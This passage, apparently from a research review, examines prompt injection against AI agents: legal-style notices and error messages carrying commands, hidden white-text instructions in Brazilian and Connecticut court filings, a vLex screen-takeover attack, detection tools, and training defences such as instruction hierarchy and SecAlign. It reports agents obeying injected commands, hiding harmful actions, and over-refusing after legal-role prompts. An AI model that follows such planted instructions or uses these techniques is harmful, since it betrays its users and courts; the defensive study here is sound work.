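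Fitting the injection to the user's task had a larger effect. On a calendar task, Korgul and colleagues changed at most a fifth of the text, replacing generic phrases with references to the event the user had asked about. The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6%. The comparison is small, and they chose this task because it was one of the two most vulnerable. Still, we would expect such an increase if the disguise explanation is correct.

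### Error messages

An agent has more reason to heed an error message than a policy footer, because when a tool fails, it has to read the message to decide what to do next. The message may also contain legitimate instructions, such as to log in again or wait a minute. Patel and Pai (2026), in *VATS*, suspected that agents would therefore follow commands in error messages more readily than the same commands in ordinary results. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder with an attacker-controlled code-search tool, using a command to email data from the user's workspace to an outsider.

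On average, the models complied 16.7% of the time when the command came in a successful search result and 50% of the time when it came in the first error message. Patel and Pai describe this as a tripling, but it rests on very few trials. Each model saw three search results and one error message, so the comparison is between two successes in twelve and two in four. Qwen3-Coder showed the opposite pattern, following the command in two of the three search results and ignoring it in the error message.

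Patel and Pai then altered the error message one feature at a time. Putting the command between the explanation of the error and some harmless text worked on all four models. Adding signs of official authority worked only on Qwen3-Coder and on GLM-5.1, which had already obeyed the original message. Presenting the error as a compliance block, the nearest thing in the study to a legal reason, worked on three models, but so did presenting it as a limit on the number of requests. They appear to have run each variant only once per model, so these comparisons are imprecise, but the compliance message had no obvious advantage.

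The same attacks all failed against Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, which flagged them as attempts to steal data. Both the attack and the model inside Gemini CLI had changed since LegalPwn, so this was not a retest. The two agents could also search code in other ways, which let them ignore the broken tool. An agent with no alternative might have given the error message more weight.

### When legal cues make models refuse

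Saying that the user has a legal role can make a model refuse more often, which is evidence against legal wording generally making models more compliant. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a law office could run on its own computers. They took harmless questions that touched on violence, crime and similar subjects, and added a sentence saying that the user was a defence lawyer or worked as counsel for a national supreme court. The sentence significantly increased refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, hardly ever refused with or without it.

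The effect also appeared with real legal documents. Llama 3.1 8B refused to extract information from 18.8% of English passages taken from Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. With the supreme court sentence added, it refused 69.0%. Gemma 4 refused almost none with or without the sentence, although the same sentence had made it more cautious on the first set of questions. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these requests already resemble ones that the models learned to refuse, and that adding a claim of authority is then enough to trigger a refusal.

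These were statements by users about themselves rather than notices hidden in documents, so they do not directly contradict Pangea's results. But they are evidence against the idea that models simply become more obedient when the law is mentioned.

### Authority and false facts

An official source might influence what a model believes more than which commands it follows. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built *AuthorityBench*, a set of 220,564 prompts, to test how citations affect a model's accuracy. The prompts cover general knowledge, science, medicine and law. Half the claims are true and half are false, and each comes with either a real or an invented citation, giving four groups of roughly 55,000 prompts. They also presented each claim without a citation for comparison. Three small models answered the full set, and four others, including Claude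 Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a sample of 15,000.

Attaching an invented citation to a true claim increased errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues describe the models as denying correct facts under pressure from authority, but the citation supported the claim, so a model that deferred to it should have been more willing to accept the claim. The three models with the largest increases in error, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also made fewer errors on false claims with invented citations. They may have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on false claims with invented citations, by up to about 5 points, which is closer to what we would expect from deference.

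In *AuthorityBench*, citations had the least effect on legal claims, and the effect was often not significant. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the distinctive style of legal writing may make models more careful, or that error rates on legal claims may have been low to begin with. The second explanation is unconvincing because a low error rate leaves more room for an increase. The prestige of the cited publication made no consistent difference in any subject. *AuthorityBench* therefore provides no evidence that legal sources are especially persuasive, though it tested citations and facts, not notices and commands.

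Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, provide much clearer evidence of deference, because their notes endorsed wrong answers. They asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a short note saying that a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. The note overturned between 45% and 88% of the previously correct answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five open-weight models, a tentative note had the least effect and a "verified" one the most, even though both named the same wrong answer. This supports the authority explanation, at least for factual claims, because the models were responding to more than the presence of an extra sentence.

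Most of the models deferred less to a user who claimed to be an expert than to a verified source. Kumar and Chopra examined whether a model handles the two in the same way internally. As a model reads, each layer of its network represents the text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists over many questions that included a source's wrong answer, then subtracted the average for the same questions without that answer. The difference, called a direction, is a pattern of change in the numbers that tends to appear when a source endorses an answer. They calculated a second direction for users in the same way.

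They could then remove a direction while the model was working and see which behaviour changed. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered state is:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how strongly the pattern is present, and the formula subtracts that much of it. If deference to sources and agreement with users relied on the same mechanism, removing either direction should reduce both by similar amounts. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the three models with the clearest results.

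| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the deference to sources in place in all three models. Deference to users and deference to sources were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction also reduced agreement with users by more than a third of the scale. The method did not work in every model. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did. Gemma-4 often accepted the false notes, but the direction tested did not reliably control whether it did.

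Training a model not to give in to mistaken users may therefore do little to stop it from trusting a document that describes itself as verified. An assistant told to pay on delivery might then pay because the supplier's letter cites an independent inspector. But Kumar and Chopra tested trivia questions, not payments, and "verified source" is not a legal phrase. A follow-up study could attribute the same false statement to a court, a regulator and an unnamed expert, and test which versions an agent acts on.

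The case that legal wording has a special effect on models therefore rests almost entirely on LegalPwn, which did not test the effect of that wording separately. Signs of authority can make models accept false facts, but their effect on whether models follow commands is inconsistent. Commands that look like part of the task have sometimes worked without any signs of authority.

### Legal text that does bind the principal

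If a developer responded to LegalPwn by making an agent ignore all legal text, the agent would also ignore text that imposes real obligations on its principal. For example, a programming agent might find useful software whose licence requires anyone who builds it into a product to publish the product's source code. Ignoring the licence could put the company in breach of it. An agent deleting old email might come across a court order to preserve records for a lawsuit, and the company could face penalties if the agent kept deleting. If an employee asks the purchasing assistant to forward a contract to an outside consultant, a confidentiality clause in the contract may forbid it.

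As with the supplier's notice of a price rise, the agent should report such terms to the employee before taking any step that might break them.

An agent can't safely follow the simpler rule of obeying legal prohibitions and ignoring legal orders, even if holding back is usually safer than acting. In LegalPwn, some of Pangea's notices prohibited the model from analysing the code, so a model that obeyed would have left its user unaware of the reverse shell. A forged order to freeze payments could also do a lot of damage to a business if its agent complied without asking anyone.

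A long contract may contain hundreds of obligations, and an agent that stopped to ask about each one would be useless, so it has to judge which ones bear on the task. One warning sign is an instruction to hide something from the principal. Confidentiality clauses often prohibit a company from telling outsiders about a contract, but a supplier has little legitimate reason to want the company's own assistant to conceal part of it from the company. All six of Pangea's notices contained an instruction of this kind. However, an attacker can leave it out, and a forged court order can match a genuine one word for word, so the agent or its principal would have to ask the court whether the order is real.

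## Hidden instructions in court filings and legal research tools

The false statement of approval in the supplier's contract was visible to anyone who opened it, but an attacker can also write text that only software will read. A PDF can store characters that a person can't see, such as white text on a white page, and most AI tools read the stored characters rather than the visible page. Concealment is this gap between what a person sees and what software extracts. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* (November 2025), Louisiana appeals judge Schlegel asked whether a court's system might take in one document while the judge reads another. Schlegel called this a thought exercise and hoped it would prove unnecessary. By August 2026, courts in Brazil and Connecticut had punished people for hiding text in filings.

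Concealment is separate from false authority. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* cites a study of nearly 200,000 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections consisted of invented skills and jobs, or text copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. These applicants hid false or irrelevant information without posing as anyone else. The forged approvals in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails, by contrast, claimed false authority without being hidden.

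A litigant may argue as forcefully as they like that a court's clerk made a mistake, but they have no right to use a filing to instruct the court's software, even in visible text. Hiding the instructions is a second wrong, because it keeps the other side from responding to them.

### The Parauapebas petition

On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, ruled on a claim for severance, overtime and hazard pay worth about R$842,500. The worker's two lawyers had put a line of white text in the petition instructing any AI to contest the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. Sagin quotes the ruling at length in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*.

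The line makes more sense as a trap for a defence lawyer who used AI to draft a reply than as an attack on the court's AI, which is how English-language accounts mostly describe it, because contesting a petition and challenging its documents are the defendant's job. The defendant never responded to the claim, so the line had no effect on the defence, and the worker won part of the claim by default.

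Accounts of how the court found the text differ. Brazil's labour courts use Galileu, an AI tool that helps judges and their staff draft rulings. In a statement carried by AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026), the regional court that built Galileu said the tool had identified the manipulation and alerted the judge. According to the AI Incident Database, Galileu also reportedly kept the hidden text from being processed. Sagin credits the judge, who noticed oddities in the document and changed the font colour to reveal the text. Both accounts could be true if an alert prompted the judge to look. Sagin also warns lawyers that, according to their public documentation, Brazilian courts' AI systems depend mostly on human review and record-keeping rather than on filtering incoming files. One detection, announced by the tool's developer, is weak evidence of how often Galileu would catch hidden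 text.

The court fined the two lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about R$84,250, out of a legal maximum of 20%, and referred them to the Pará bar. Brazil's code of civil procedure normally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, but the court held that this protection covers representing a client, not sabotaging the justice system. It also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the petition, whether or not any AI read the command.

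### *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*

Matthew Elliott was suing a weight-loss surgery company in Connecticut without a lawyer. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default judgment, which the clerk had already refused. The motion had tiny white text at the top and bottom instructing any AI reviewing it to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's decision. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge, Walter Spader, noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper.

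eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (2026) recounts that on 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain the hidden text at a hearing and warned against concealing text in filings. Elliott then filed three more documents with hidden content. The first contained nonsense in white text on a white background. Elliott filed the other two on the morning of the hearing, one containing a greeting and a hope that the court couldn't see it, and the other a link to a video.

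Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review motions, so no AI reviewed this one. Spader sanctioned Elliott anyway on 6 August. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote, as quoted in Berman (2026), *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. Spader reasoned that a concealed lie is improper even if its intended victim never reads it. He also compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, a private approach to the judge by one side. The hidden text could also have affected the other side's lawyers, who might have used AI to read the motion.

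Connecticut had adopted rules on AI in court filings only two months earlier. Ward (2026) explains in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* that, under these rules, anyone who signs a filing confirms that they have independently checked any citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI generated for it. Spader pointed out that such a rule covers an AI system's output, whereas Elliott had tampered with the input. A filer could check every citation and still hide a command in the margin. Spader therefore relied on the older duty of good faith and on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings.

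Brazil's rule that a judge must review whatever an AI tool produces has a similar weakness. If hidden text causes a tool to leave an argument out of a summary, the judge may check every sentence in the summary and find no mistake. The judge would have to read the filing to notice the omission.

Elliott said the first message was an audit to find out whether the court was using AI, and the later ones were jokes. Spader did not believe this. In an email to 404 Media, quoted in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Elliott argued that the instruction could do no harm because either no AI would read it, or an AI would read it and confirm the suspicion. But Elliott could have tested for AI use without instructing the AI to take one side. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, found a research paper whose hidden text asked any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase and otherwise leave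 the review unchanged, so that the authors could tell if a reviewer had used AI. Spader would probably still have objected to the concealment if Elliott had done this.

404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against the motion and, when asked about prompt injection, replied that it had noticed the command and ignored it. 404 Media tried this only once and did not test the same motion without the hidden text, so the result is weak evidence of how the command would affect other tools.

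Spader's only sanction was to withdraw Elliott's access to electronic filing, so Elliott must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks this will prevent further injections, but Elliott told 404 Media that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning. Printing removes most hidden text, because white text, text outside the page boundary and text behind a picture leave no ink on the paper. Faint or tiny text can remain, as Elliott says, but a careful reader has some chance of seeing it.

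### A false login screen in Vincent

In December 2025 the security company PromptArmor published *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, which describes an attack on Vincent, vLex's legal research assistant. In PromptArmor's test, a lawyer uploads a document found online, such as a study of case law. White text at the bottom of the document contains an invented quotation in which a witness appears to describe some web code, with the code included.

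The lawyer asks Vincent to list the document's direct quotations, and Vincent includes the invented one. The lawyer's browser then treats the code in the answer as part of vLex's page and runs it. The code fills the window with the attacker's website, which imitates the vLex login screen. If the lawyer enters a password, the attacker receives it.

PromptArmor found that Vincent's answers could also run scripts in the browser. Because vLex stored the conversations, a script could run again whenever someone reopened one. An attacker might have used this to steal the token that keeps a user logged in and reach confidential client files. PromptArmor did not report being able to run code on vLex's servers or take data directly from other customers. vLex made changes in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before publication. PromptArmor reported no real victims. It sells monitoring of AI suppliers,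 so it had a commercial reason to publicise the flaw.

Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, describe all three cases as the same attack. All three documents hid their content in the same way, but only the two court filings contained instructions for a model. In the vLex case, Vincent supplied the quotations it was asked for, so a model trained never to follow instructions in a document could have given the same answer.

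The serious failure came afterwards, when the browser ran part of the answer as code. This flaw is easier to fix than prompt injection in general, because web developers have long known how to display untrusted text as plain characters. Doing so serves much the same purpose as a parameterised query does for a database. If the tool had done this, the lawyer would have seen a strange quotation full of code instead of a login screen.

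### Three cases compared

| Case | Did anything inspect the document before a model read it? | What could the tool do? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parauapebas | Yes, according to the court that built Galileu | Help draft a ruling | Galileu, the judge or both |
| *Elliott* | No, and no model read it | Nothing, because the court used no AI to review filings | The judge, on paper |
| vLex | Apparently not | Put working code on the user's screen | PromptArmor, which had planted the text |

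Lee and Wood conclude that the Connecticut filing was the least dangerous of the three, and they recommend ranking AI tools by what they can do instead of what they can read. That is sensible for the risk of stolen passwords, but a slanted summary could also be serious if a judge relied on it, and it would be much harder to detect. Courts would probably not have heard of a hidden command that worked, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often people try this or succeed.

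Lee and Wood also advise checking documents when they arrive, because no one can tell from the output alone whose instructions a model followed. For a simple manual check, Sagin suggests selecting everything in a PDF, copying it and pasting it into a plain text editor, where white text becomes visible. The test takes seconds but can miss text. According to Murray, some text-extraction software ignores characters that are in a switched-off layer or outside the page's outer boundary, while ChatGPT can still read them. A lawyer could therefore find nothing unusual in the pasted text and still give the AI a file containing text the lawyer hasn't seen.

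### Comparing the extracted text with the page

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, automates the check. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to a model. For each one, it makes an image of that part of the page and applies optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text back into characters. If *E* is the extracted text, *V* is the text OCR finds in the image, and *S* is the set of suspicious passages, the tool reports:

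*S* ∩ (*E* − *V*)

PhantomLint reports passages that look like instructions and are in the file but not visible on the page. Because it compares the file with the page, it does not depend on how the author hid the text. It found the hidden prompts in all 26 files that Murray built using different hiding methods, including a font that displays every letter as a blank. It also found at least part of the hidden prompt in each of 113 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers.

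When Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a machine learning conference, it flagged three, all false alarms, for a false positive rate of about 0.09%. Murray had chosen this collection because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, yet the tool found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

The results on real documents are also less impressive than they look, because Murray found many of the 113 by searching the web for stock phrases, and PhantomLint's default search checks text against a list of ten similar phrases. The invented witness quotation in the vLex attack resembles none of them, so the tool might well have skipped it without checking whether it was hidden. Dropping the phrase search would catch more hidden text, but every OCR mistake could then raise an alarm, and the 0.09% rate would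 no longer apply.

A tool could instead give the model only the text that OCR reads from the page. This would keep out most hidden text but introduce OCR errors. Sagin lists conversion to plain text among the defences that one Brazilian court recommends, but ordinary conversion keeps the hidden words and discards the colour and size that would reveal them, so the tool has to compare the text with the page before converting it.

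None of this helps with the supplier's contract, whose statement that the confirmation has been approved appears both in the file and on the page. *E* − *V* is therefore empty and there is nothing to report, even if the first step has marked the statement as suspicious. The same is true of visible contract clauses addressed to AI reviewers. Murray deliberately excluded visible text because documents often quote instructions for legitimate reasons. Spader's decision, for example, reproduces Elliott's hidden command in full.

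### What sanctions and computer-crime law can reach

Sanctions work best on people whom a court can identify and who have something to lose. The lawyers in Parauapebas had signed the petition and needed their licences. Losing the right to practise is a much greater threat than the fine, which might not deter someone who thought only about money. Even if detection were certain, a fine of 10% of the claim would cost less than the expected gain from a trick that raised the chance of winning the full amount by more than 10 percentage points. The client would collect that gain and the lawyers would pay the fine, but lawyers often take a share of what they win.

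Other Brazilian cases soon followed. In June 2026, the Rondônia state bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hiding commands in a petition (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). In July, the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) recorded a fine in Bahia, where Galileu had again detected the hidden text. The lawyers in both cases may have filed their petitions before the first fine, so these cases do not show that it failed to deter anyone. Elliott is a clearer example of failed deterrence, having hidden more text after an explicit warning, although the later text contained no commands.

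Court sanctions do not apply to a stranger who leaves a document online for lawyers to find, as in PromptArmor's test, because that person has filed nothing. The person may also be anonymous or abroad. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law instead, but Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer crime statute, fits indirect injection poorly.

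Much of the act depends on someone accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. Someone who plants an instruction in their own web page doesn't get past any access restriction. The agent does enter restricted areas, such as its user's mailbox, but it has the user's permission, which makes this another example of the confused deputy problem.

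Another part of the act covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorisation. Khanna doubts that ordinary sentences qualify, and also doubts whether the attacker caused the damage if an agent chose the steps in between. The second doubt seems more serious, because the word "information" looks broad enough to include ordinary sentences. A slanted summary might also not count as damage to a computer.

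The gap may be narrower than Khanna suggests. Khanna cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers SQL injection unauthorised access even though the attacker only types into a box open to every visitor to the website. A court could reason the same way about text written to misuse an agent. US criminal law also punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to do something that would be a crime if the instigator did it, but it is unclear whether this applies when the intermediary is software. An attacker who logged in to vLex with a password stolen through Vincent would have committed ordinary unauthorised access. The act is hardest to apply where the agent does everything, as in the Superhuman mail leak.

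Khanna would extend the act to cases where someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's objectives. "Compels" is difficult to define. The sellers in Wang and colleagues' experiment influenced a shopping assistant with text attached to their own products, and a loosely worded law could make that a crime.

Khanna also proposes making companies that deploy agents liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions. Unlike an anonymous attacker, a company can be found and made to pay. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers against attacks such as SQL injection. But such liability requires some idea of what a reasonable precaution is. Displaying the model's answers as plain text was an obvious precaution for Vincent's login screen. It is harder to say what a company should have done when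 a model treats a false sentence in a contract as true.

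## How models tell who is speaking, and what training adds

A company that deploys an agent rarely trains the model itself. It relies on the developer to have trained the model to give less weight to an instruction in a supplier's contract than to one from an employee. Developers have worked on this since at least 2024, and their models now resist most familiar injections. How well they resist unfamiliar ones is less clear and depends on what the training teaches.

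### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. The researchers ranked system messages first, user messages second and tool output last, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking when instructions conflicted.

The training also covered compatible instructions, because a model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless. The researchers split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They produced injections for web browsing by training a second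 model to write them into search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first.

The training improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training data, such as injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in a system message was much less effective. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

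"The Instruction Hierarchy" makes the simplifying assumption that a model should ignore every instruction it finds in tool output. This suits an assistant summarising a contract, but not an agent whose tool has returned an error message asking it to log in again. The hierarchy also settles only conflicts between instructions, so it doesn't address the supplier's false approval, which is a claim.

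*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises some violations more heavily than others. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also reinforce the ranking, because models in recorded conversations nearly always follow the system message. If an application puts a stranger's text under a system or user tag, the training therefore makes the model more likely to follow that text.

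### Teaching a model to prefer the right answer

StruQ, an early defence, trained models on inputs containing injections, paired with the answers they should have given. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, saw a weakness in this. A language model can produce an astronomical number of different answers, so making one of them more likely has little effect on the probability of any other, including the one the attacker wants. SecAlign uses both the right answer and the wrong one, and trains the model to prefer the first. It works as follows:

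1. Take an example from a public collection of instructions, along with its data and a good answer. One example asks for a Python function, and its data specify that the function should test whether a number is prime.
2. Pick another example at random and append its instruction to the first example's data. In this case, the appended text asks whether dinosaurs exist.
3. Label the answer to the original instruction as preferred and the answer to the appended one as rejected. The collection already contains both, so nobody has to write them.
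4. Adjust the model so that the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

In 10% of the examples, the appended text also imitated the markers that separate parts of a conversation. The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training models on human preferences. It compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. Let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of a ratio, namely the probability that the model in training gives to answer *y* over the probability that the frozen copy gives it. If *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ the rejected one, training reduces the loss

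*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)])

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both values of *r* are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training opens a gap of 20 between them, the loss falls to about 0.13. Measuring changes against the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

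The strongest attacks in the tests used the model's internal values to search for strings of text that would work, a method SecAlign's training had not included. They succeeded 97% of the time against the original Llama 3 8B, 45% against the version trained with StruQ and 8% against the version trained with SecAlign. The model's ordinary answers did not get worse. But these were easy conditions for testing a defence meant for agents, because the model had no tools and the injected instruction was only to print a particular word.

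*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the method for agents. It puts the injected instruction at a random position in the data, since a model trained only on injections at the end might learn to ignore the end. It also takes both the preferred and the rejected answers from the original model, so that training changes little besides the response to injections. The training examples still consist of commands, which may be one reason a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way did no better than ordinary Llama against the false claims of permission in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails.

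### Measuring which role a model perceives

Both methods rely on the model being able to identify the source of each piece of text. Ye and colleagues tested this by examining the internals of models. They argue that prompt injection results from role confusion, in which a model treats text as coming from the role it sounds like, regardless of its tag.

The researchers used a role probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. To build it, they made five versions of each passage of ordinary web text, each wrapped in a different tag: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. They ran the model on every version, recorded its internal state at each token, and trained the probe to identify the tag from that state. The words were the same under every tag, so the probe could succeed only by detecting the tag's effect.

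Given a new token, the probe estimates the probability of each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness":

Userness(*t*) = *P*(user | *h*ₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the model's internal state at token *t*. They define similar measures for the other roles.

The researchers first tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. With the correct tags, the reasoning scored an average of 85% on the measure for reasoning. It scored 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation under a user tag. Although the probe had learned only from tags, its scores barely changed when the tags were missing or wrong.

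In the test that matters most for agents, Ye and colleagues took user-written text from 200 real conversations and placed it under a tool tag, as happens when a web page contains a command phrased like a user's request. The text's average Userness remained between 76% and 88% across the four models tested. The probability of the tool role, the correct role, never exceeded 20%.

They then checked whether Userness was related to an agent's behaviour. They wrote 212 templates around a single command to send a private file to an outsider. Some attributed the command to the user, while others attributed it to a different role or used different formatting. They hid the resulting text in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 trials, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the band with the lowest Userness and 70% in the band with the highest. Templates that named the user as the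 source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. Userness also predicted success among those templates alone, so it measured more than whether the text mentioned the user.

An attacker can also imitate the model's own reasoning, which the model normally acts on without questioning. Ye and colleagues tested such forgeries on six OpenAI models from 2025. With harmful requests, the forgeries succeeded about 60% of the time, and absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. Paraphrasing the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style of the model's reasoning reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style was responsible.

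The probes also rated text as less like a system message the later it appeared, and adding system tags made no difference. This could explain why models attend less to longer system prompts.

Ye and colleagues probed only four open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent roles differently. Outsiders can't check this for most leading models, because their developers don't release the internal states.

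The researchers also conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but their evidence does not establish this. A model might record a tag in two ways, one that overlaps with style and one that does not. A probe trained on plain web text might rely mostly on the first and miss the second. The experiments show that style strongly affects the signal the probes measure and that this signal predicts behaviour, but they do not rule out a separate, more accurate record of where the text came from.

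Role confusion might explain why forged quotations worked so well in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test. The assistant might treat a quoted message that sounds like the user as the user's own words, even in a supplier's email, but not treat the supplier's description of the same permission that way. Nobody appears to have run role probes on those emails. A simpler explanation is that the assistant knew it was reading a quotation and believed it was genuine.

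### Recognising a source or recognising an attack

Suppose a web page contains an instruction to upload a file of passwords, and an agent refuses to follow it. Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. The agent may have recognised that the instruction came from a web page, which has no authority over it, or it may have recognised a request to upload passwords as a typical attack. A benchmark counts the refusal as a success in either case.

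An agent that can identify where a command came from can ignore a new attack however it is phrased, but one that relies on familiar patterns has to learn each new pattern. Public benchmarks mostly reuse known attacks, and developers can train on similar ones. So if models rely on recognising familiar attacks, we would expect them to score very well on benchmarks and fail when attackers change their methods.

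Ye and colleagues found this pattern in their agent tests. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on five of the six models. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

Relying on familiar patterns also creates problems for legitimate users. An agent that distrusts every request to upload a file will sometimes obstruct an employee who has good reason to upload one. An agent that identified sources correctly could distrust the same request on a web page and still obey the employee.

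### Attackers who respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests of 12 defences that Willison summarised. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break it, either an automated search or a competition with more than 500 human participants. They gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

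Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%, and the attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. On a selected subset of tasks and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

These figures describe what determined attackers can eventually achieve, so they do not mean that 96% of malicious emails would work. The human result counts the whole group as successful if any member found a working attack. The researchers also tested different defences in different ways, so the results do not show which defence is best. They do show that a low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a persistent attacker.

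Earlier research on image classifiers had similarly found that training against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, meaningful robustness came only from generating attacks against the model during training, and it extended only to the kinds of attack used. Chen and colleagues had considered doing this for SecAlign, but the available methods were too slow, so they prepared all the attacks in advance.

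### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In the 41 scenarios, agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Four of the scenarios came from a pilot round, which the results exclude.

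Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing the attack in its final answer. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly what action they needed, which real attackers usually would not. The organisers asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the results concern the models alone.

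Attacks succeeded against every model tested, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attempts in which the agent also concealed what it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the other criteria. A payment or a leaked file may do damage even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

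Differences in general ability explain little of the variation in attack success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training matters more, which fits the low rates for every Claude and GPT model in the competition.

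The results are also some evidence against the claim that models only recognise familiar attacks. If Opus 4.5 had only learned a list of known attacks, hundreds of people looking for new ones should have beaten it more often than once in 200 attempts. However, many participants probably tried well-known tricks, and the attacks that did beat Opus 4.5 were unusually powerful. When the organisers tried 44 of them on the other models, the attacks succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time.

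The organisers used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Impersonating an authority or the user succeeded in 3.4% of about 111,000 attempts. The most successful strategy, forged reasoning, succeeded 4.3% of the time, and the least successful, emotional manipulation, 1.6%. Claiming authority was therefore close to average, as it was in the TRAP benchmark.

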